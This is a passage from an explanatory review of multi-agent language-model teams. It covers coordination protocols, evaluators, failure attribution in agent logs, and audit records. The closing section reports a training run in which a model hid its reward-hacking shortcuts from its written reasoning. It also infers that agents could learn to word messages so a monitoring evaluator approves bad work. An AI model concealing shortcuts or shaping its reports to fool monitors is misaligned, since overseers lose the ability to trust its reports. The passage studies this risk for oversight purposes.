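- Fixed order: the agents take turns. Each reads the finished work of all earlier agents, then chooses its own role or sits out.
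- Broadcast: all the agents announce the roles they intend to take, then decide again after seeing the announcements.
- Fully autonomous: all the agents choose and work at the same time, knowing only which roles agents took on earlier tasks.

A judge model marked each result from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness, and the score is the total divided by 16. On tasks with several dependent phases, 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 with the fixed order and 0.767 with the coordinator, or average marks of 3.5 and 3.1. The fixed order also scored higher with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713).

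In a pilot with eight GPT-4.1 mini agents, the fixed order scored 0.724, the coordinator 0.640, broadcast 0.510 and full autonomy 0.503. Dochkina concludes that agents do best with a little structure and a lot of freedom.

None of these protocols has an evaluator. The coordinator assigns roles before the work starts and never sees the results, so its lower score is evidence about planning in advance. The fully autonomous agents don't represent free-form conversation well, because they can't read each other's work on the current task and often duplicate it. The fixed-order protocol is much closer to a conversation, though each agent speaks only once.

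The winning protocol also gave agents more information. Its last agent could read 15 finished contributions, while the coordinator's workers saw none. Testing a coordinator that assigned roles to agents working in sequence would have shown whether the hierarchy or the missing information caused the lower score. The tasks were synthetic and only models judged the answers. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may prefer longer answers.

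In a separate test with eight agents, freedom to choose roles raised Claude's score from 0.574 to 0.594 and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina infers that agents need a minimum level of ability to organise themselves. Results from two models aren't enough to locate that minimum, and GLM-5 still did better choosing its own roles in a fixed order than working under the coordinator. A weaker model may be able to choose its own role well if it can see what the other agents have done.

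### Parallel workers against a relay of experts

Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, held the acceptance check constant. Their agents edited a program that trains a small language model, and the system kept an edit only if it lowered the error on held-out text. This rule applied to all three arrangements:

- A single agent proposed one edit per round.
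- Three workers proposed edits separately. If more than one edit helped, a coordinator tried to merge them, and the system kept the merged version only if it beat the best single edit.
- Three experts edited one shared program in a relay of six turns before any training took place.

With five minutes for each training run, the parallel workers made seven improvements in 50 rounds and the experts made three. However, the workers could do more runs in each round. Over the 50 rounds, they could test 150 edits, plus any merged versions, while the experts could test 50 programs, apart from repairs after a crash. The number of improvements per test was therefore about the same for both groups.

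The two arrangements also found different kinds of improvement. The workers tended to repeat one idea, such as shrinking the same part of the network. The experts combined several changes at once, but their programs broke more often. Shen and colleagues used a relay because unrestricted communication could greatly increase the number of crashes, so the experiment did not test free conversation.

Every arrangement had the same evaluator, so the differences in results come from how the agents generated and combined ideas. Even the coordinator's merged program had to pass the evaluator's measurement to be accepted.

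### Later comparisons at equal budgets

Giving a team more computation can improve its results even if the agents gain nothing from each other. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of more computation from that of collaboration on 12 long tasks, including writing fast code and formal proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could call an automatic scorer at any time. Agents in the flat teams shared a forum but had no roles or manager.

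If agents work separately and the system keeps the best result, the expected score is approximately:

expected best of N = μ + σ · a(N)

Here μ is the average score of one agent, σ is the standard deviation, and a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten agents. On a machine-learning task where single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, the formula predicts 70.3 for the best of ten. The best of ten separate agents actually scored 69.1, while a team of ten averaged 79.0, so sharing work added about ten points beyond the gain from extra attempts. Teams of ten also beat the best of ten separate agents on seven of the other 11 tasks.

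Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. Using separate teams requires a reliable way to choose the winning team, which the scorer provided.

Wang and colleagues also tested teams with a manager who assigned the work, and found that adding the manager made them perform worse than teams without one. Both kinds of team had the same scorer, so this is evidence against central planning on these tasks, not against evaluation.

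Other comparisons find little benefit from teams of any kind. In 2026 experiments on machine-learning engineering, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* found no significant gain over one strong agent from delegation, parallel peers or messages between peers. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams when both had the same number of thinking tokens.

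The audit by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows how much a team's measured advantage depends on the baseline. Teams beat one attempt by a single agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and combine them. Against baselines with repeated attempts or matched resources, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the benefits of teams, so this average may not represent the wider literature.

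### Splitting the task first

In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating coordination from the division of work. They gave the same five agents, all running on Qwen3-Next-80B, sets of reasoning questions. In the central system, a controller planned the work, chose workers, reviewed their results and could order a revision. In the peer system, the agent holding a question could answer it, split it or forward it to another agent.

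A separate coordinator could also split each question before either system received it. The table shows only the settings in which nearly all the work went to one system. Each cell gives the central system's accuracy first and the peer system's second.

| Test | Whole question | Small pieces | Larger pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 21.7% / 95.3% | 75.0% / 88.3% | 74.7% / 88.7% |
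| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% / 48.1% | 60.0% / 58.1% | 65.9% / 58.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on BBH | 66.2% / 84.1% | 82.4% / 85.6% | 84.1% / 83.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 70.5% / 64.3% | 83.9% / 83.9% | 84.8% / 58.6% |
| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8% / 55.4% | 63.3% / 69.8% | 73.0% / 68.3% |
| SMFR (reasoning) | 24.3% / 4.2% | 41.1% / 34.4% | 36.5% / 29.5% |

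When the question was split into small pieces, peers led on three tests and the central system on two. With larger pieces, the central system led on five of the six, though one lead was only 0.2 points. A controller's plan and review may be more useful when each piece still involves many decisions. Splitting the question often mattered more than who handled the pieces. On BBH, it raised the central system's accuracy by over 50 points.

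Peng and colleagues emphasise that a setting between the two extremes had the highest average in five of the six cases. They tried 13 intermediate settings and only two extremes, so the intermediate settings had more chances to score high. One of the winning settings sent all the pieces to the peer system, so its advantage can't have come from mixing the two systems. The central system's review always came together with its planning, so these results don't separate the effect of evaluation from that of planning.

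### A manager that can send work back

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, varied the manager's authority while keeping the team's roles the same. A researcher, an analyst, a writer and a critic used product specifications and customer reviews to produce two business reports on each of 43 laptops, one as a flat team and one as a hierarchical team. The flat team's manager could only give advisory verdicts, as comments, while the hierarchical team's manager could give binding ones by ordering up to two revisions.

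Five judge models rated the flat team's reports slightly higher for usefulness (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5) and higher for clarity. The hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens. Its reports were not longer than the flat team's, but they contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could".

The hierarchical team's first drafts were statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's reports on textual measures such as hedging and vocabulary variety. This suggests that revision caused the difference. Each revision was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity, although the manager may also have ordered more revisions for reports that were already harder to write.

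This is the most direct of these tests of an evaluator's authority, but the managers differed in what they read as well as in their power to reject. The hierarchical manager read the team's whole record after every step, while the flat manager read only the latest output. The same five models that filled the team's roles also judged the reports, and there were no human raters.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work and harms it when the manager can only give feedback. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first. A script could check the specifications in the reports, but both teams already got nearly all of them right, so a manager had almost no errors to correct.

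## Whether people can inspect how a decision was reached

Quality and cost are only part of the case for an evaluator. A team whose decisions pass through one component should also be easier to inspect: a person should be able to reconstruct from the record what the team decided, on what evidence, and where an error entered. That claim combines four separate questions:

- Is the record complete? It may contain what the agents wrote but not what they read.
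- Can a reader find the decision? It may sit in one message out of hundreds.
- Can a reader trace an error to its source? The agent that announced a wrong answer may have copied it from another.
- Was the stated reason the real one? A model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice.

A decision can be hard to find in a complete transcript. A tidy log is easier to follow, but the reason it records for the decision may be false.

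### One decision, recorded twice

The evaluator on the web-service team rejected the theory about the database query. In a chat, that exchange might start with the log agent writing, "Lots of database timeouts since 14:10." The code agent answers, "The 13:55 release rewrote the search query, so that's probably overloading the database," and the performance agent adds, "Timing fits." The evaluator then writes, "Ran the new query alone on the test server. Still 0.2 seconds, so not that." The code agent replies, "OK, the release also cut the database connections. Checking."

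A decision log, which records each decision with its evidence and reason, would contain an entry like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Send the query theory back to the workers |
| Standard | A test must reproduce the slowdown |
| Evidence | Pages loaded in 0.2 seconds with only the new query changed and the slow hour's traffic replayed |
| Reason | The new query alone does not slow the pages |
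| Next step | The workers propose another cause |

The entry makes the decision easy to find. A reader of the chat has to notice that "so not that" was a binding rejection and guess what standard the evaluator applied, which is easy with five messages and much harder with several hundred.

But the chat preserves things that the entry loses. It shows that the code agent was the first to blame the query and was unsure about it, and that the performance agent agreed on timing alone. It also shows that the release came 15 minutes before the slowdown, which a careful reader might question. And the entry is a summary, so it can distort the evidence, much as handoff notes can soften a requirement. (BRED, the automated research system, reduces this risk by allowing only facts in its log's lessons.)

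Neither record mentions the idle processor or contains a decision to look at the database first. A log can therefore look complete even though the choice that mattered most never went through the evaluator. A well-designed harness would keep both records and link each log entry to the messages and test results it was based on.

### What the record leaves out

The best evidence on whether records are complete comes from research on failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard dataset, Who&When, which has 184 labelled failures from 127 agent systems.

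The label marks the "decisive error". Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

Here τ(i,t) is the same run with that action corrected and the later actions adjusted to follow from it. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one gets the label.

Three experts spent 84 hours in total labeling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. They sometimes had to visit the same websites as an agent to find out whether it had missed information or the sites didn't have it. One system's logs were so long that the researchers used only 30 questions from one of its two benchmarks. We can't tell from these figures whether a different kind of record would have made inspection quicker.

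The Who&When logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. If an agent reports a wrong date, the log doesn't show whether it misread a correct source or copied a wrong one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that people cannot reliably attribute 21% or more of the Who&When failures from such logs.

They collected 220 failures with much fuller records, then removed parts of the records and asked a model to find the error:

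| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata (such as agents' configurations and the system's design) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The full record nearly doubled step accuracy, but the model still named the wrong step 70% of the time. It also had the correct answer to the original task, which a person diagnosing a real failure may not have. Without that answer, step accuracy fell to 26%. Letting the model rerun parts of the task to test its guesses raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%.

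Central orchestration did not visibly help the model find the right step. It did so in 30.8% of failures from Magentic-One, which has fixed roles and an orchestrator, and in 30.6% of those from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task. Both systems worked on questions from the same two benchmarks, but they also differ in other ways.

The two datasets also assign blame differently, which matters for teams with an evaluator. Who&When attributes a failure to the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the step at which failure became inevitable, so they blame a verifier that should have caught a mistake and didn't. If the web-service evaluator had read only the messages and accepted the query theory, the code agent would probably be at fault under Who&When's rule, and the evaluator would be at fault under Chen and colleagues' rule. Anyone repairing the system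 would want to know about both errors.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

In the original Who&When tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred. Later methods are considerably more accurate, partly because they reorganise the log before giving it to a model.

Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested several ways of presenting the same log. The simplest only groups consecutive steps by the same agent. An "influence graph" adds a summary of what each group received and produced, and links showing where a later group reused earlier work in a way connected to the failure.

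In the full system, one model decides how to divide the log and builds the graph, and another model checks it. A reader then starts from a suspicious point and follows its links back, moving the blame to an earlier step only if the original log confirms that the error began there. For the web service, the reader might start at the team's final report and trace the error back to the code agent's first message about the query.

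The table gives step accuracy on the 126 Who&When failures from automatically generated teams. Claude Opus 5 processed only 125 of them.

| Form of the log | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 46.4% | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| Grouped by agent | 48.8% | 48.4% | 45.2% |
| Full graph system | 55.2% | 54.0% | 53.2% |

Structure helped the weaker models much more than it helped Opus 5. Grouping alone more than doubled the weaker models' accuracy without adding any information, so something about the raw format must have made the task harder for them. Opus 5 got 11 more of the 125 failures right with the full system than with the raw log, and some of that gain may come from the full system making many more model calls.

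Structure did not always help. Grouping lowered Opus 5's accuracy at naming the agent from 67.2% to 63.2%, although the full system raised it to 71.2%. The full system found the right step in only 29.3% of the 58 failures from Magentic-One, compared with 22.4% for a single reading of the raw log.

In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), filtering logs down to focused evidence improved all six attribution methods tested. The best combination identified the agent responsible for the failure in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), however, two structured methods became worse at identifying the agent on some longer logs. The paper suggests that such methods may miss failures that don't fit their structure. A decision log may also miss a failure if it has no field for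 what went wrong.

In all these tests, software reorganised a finished transcript. None examined a decision log written during the run, which could also record things the transcript lacks, such as the standard the evaluator applied.

The benchmarks can be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 on one of them. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on errors that researchers had inserted and worse on natural ones, so which of them scored higher overall depended on the mix of errors.

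Newer datasets often insert errors so that the cause of each failure is known. Who&When Pro, as described in *ReCast* (2026), has 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on the dataset's team runs because attribution on the single-agent runs is "nearly saturated". Inserted errors in one agent's work are therefore fairly easy to find now, but this is weak evidence that natural errors that spread through a team are easy to find too.

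### Records of what remains to be done

A transcript doesn't necessarily show what work remains, who is responsible for it, or what evidence settled it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, propose a system called iCORE that keeps three linked records:

- what the agents did and produced
- each piece of work (an "obligation"), with its status and the agent assigned to it
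- the action and evidence behind every change to an obligation

For the web service, the code agent could be assigned the obligation "find the cause", and iCORE would not accept it as finished without a valid test result.

The audit looks for unsupported work and for misassignment, where another agent would do the job better by more than a set margin. To test it, the researchers gave three agents simple structured tasks and deliberately introduced faults into half the runs. They scored each monitor's detection with F1, which combines precision P (the share of its alarms that were correct) and recall R (the share of defects it found):

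F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| What the monitor used | Unsupported work (F1) | Misassignment (F1) | Final task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 0.356 |
| Record of actions | 0.952 | 0 | 0.356 |
| Record of obligations | 0 | 1.000 | 0.495 |
| Trace, read by a judge model | 0.640 | 0.031 | 0.356 |
| All three records, without feedback | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.356 |
| All three records, with feedback | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

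The judge found much of the unsupported work but almost none of the misassignments. It was a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and was given only the last 12 events, so a stronger judge with the whole trace might do much better. A rule-based monitor that used only the actions scored 0.952 on unsupported work, which suggests that the judge's limited ability was a bigger problem there than missing information. The three records contain exactly the information that defines the two defects, which makes the perfect scores less impressive.

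Keeping full records without acting on them left performance at 0.356. Feedback raised it to 0.667, but the feedback included a recommended repair, and the system made an agent wait if its next action would have made things worse. The gain therefore shows what a controller can do with good records, but does not show whether people can understand them. Each system had only 18 runs, in which the agents chose from ready-made lists of actions and did not solve the tasks themselves.

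A complete record can still contain bad evidence. In a separate simulation that used a small neural network instead of the language model, the researchers made the checks accept wrong results 65% of the time. iCORE's own quality score barely changed, from 0.818 to 0.812, but final performance fell from 1.000 to 0.704.

### A transparency score without human readers

Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee (2025), in *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, tried to measure transparency directly. Three agents answered 50 reading-comprehension questions in a fixed sequence: one classified the question, one retrieved information and drafted an answer, and one polished it. The researchers varied where the checks took place:

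- Central: one check of the final answer.
- Distributed: each agent checked its own output and retried if it failed.
- Hybrid: the system added checks only when needed, for instance when its confidence in the retrieved information was low.

| Checks | Helpfulness | Task completion | Relevance | Transparency | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 22.0 |
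| Distributed | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 102.4 |
| Hybrid | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 20.9 |

Distributed checks raised the transparency score but made runs almost five times as long. The central and hybrid designs gave answers of similar quality in much less time.

A language model assigned the transparency score, using a custom prompt to judge how clearly the agents explained their reasoning and use of tools. Agents that check their own work probably write more about it, which could raise the score even if it doesn't help a person find the decision. The score doesn't measure whether an explanation is true. The distributed agents did not converse freely, so the result doesn't show that free-form conversation is more transparent than a team with an evaluator.

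Before reporting these scores, Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee rate central control's transparency as "High" because its decisions leave a single trail, and they describe distributed systems as harder to debug. The measured scores suggest that central control is less transparent than distributed systems. Neither the rating nor the scores involved human readers.

The other evidence also lacks a test with people. iCORE defines a team as auditable if its records have certain properties, and Bakish and colleagues borrowed ideas from engineers' debugging tools but measured how well models, rather than people, used them. A direct test would give people a transcript and a decision log of the same run, then measure how quickly and accurately they found the decision and the error. Without such a test, the claim that an evaluator makes a team easier for people to inspect rests on how the system is designed.

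### When the stated reason is not the real one

Even a complete, well-organised record can contain false reasons. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns that a model's written reasoning does not always faithfully describe how it reached its answer. Training can make written reasoning less faithful.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

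*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to how often the model used words related to such shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall.

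If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Of these, unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the words would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

The same could happen if designers train workers on an evaluator's verdicts about their messages. Suppose the evaluator marks down any message that admits to an untested claim. A worker can earn a better verdict by running the test or by leaving out the admission, and training would reward both. The transcript would look cleaner but be less informative, and an evaluator that reads only messages would approve more bad work. This is an inference from results on one model's reasoning, and Google's run did not test whether it holds for messages between agents.

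An evaluator that only responds during a run doesn't change the worker's underlying model. The worker may still learn from a rejection how to word its next message so that the evaluator accepts it, but that lesson normally disappears when the run ends. It can persist if the harness saves the feedback for later runs, or if developers train a model on the messages that the evaluator accepted. Designers can limit this risk by basing training rewards on independent tests of the work and using the evaluator's reading of messages only for monitoring.

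An evaluator's stated reasons also need checking if the evaluator is a language model, because the reason in the log is more text from the model and may not be what led to the verdict. This problem does not arise when a fixed rule makes the decision, such as accepting an edit only if sign-ups rise, because the rule is the real reason. One way to test a model's logged reason is to change the evidence and ask for the verdict again. If the web-service evaluator still rejected the query theory after reading that the test pages took 2 seconds to load, the load time in its log entry could not have been the real reason.
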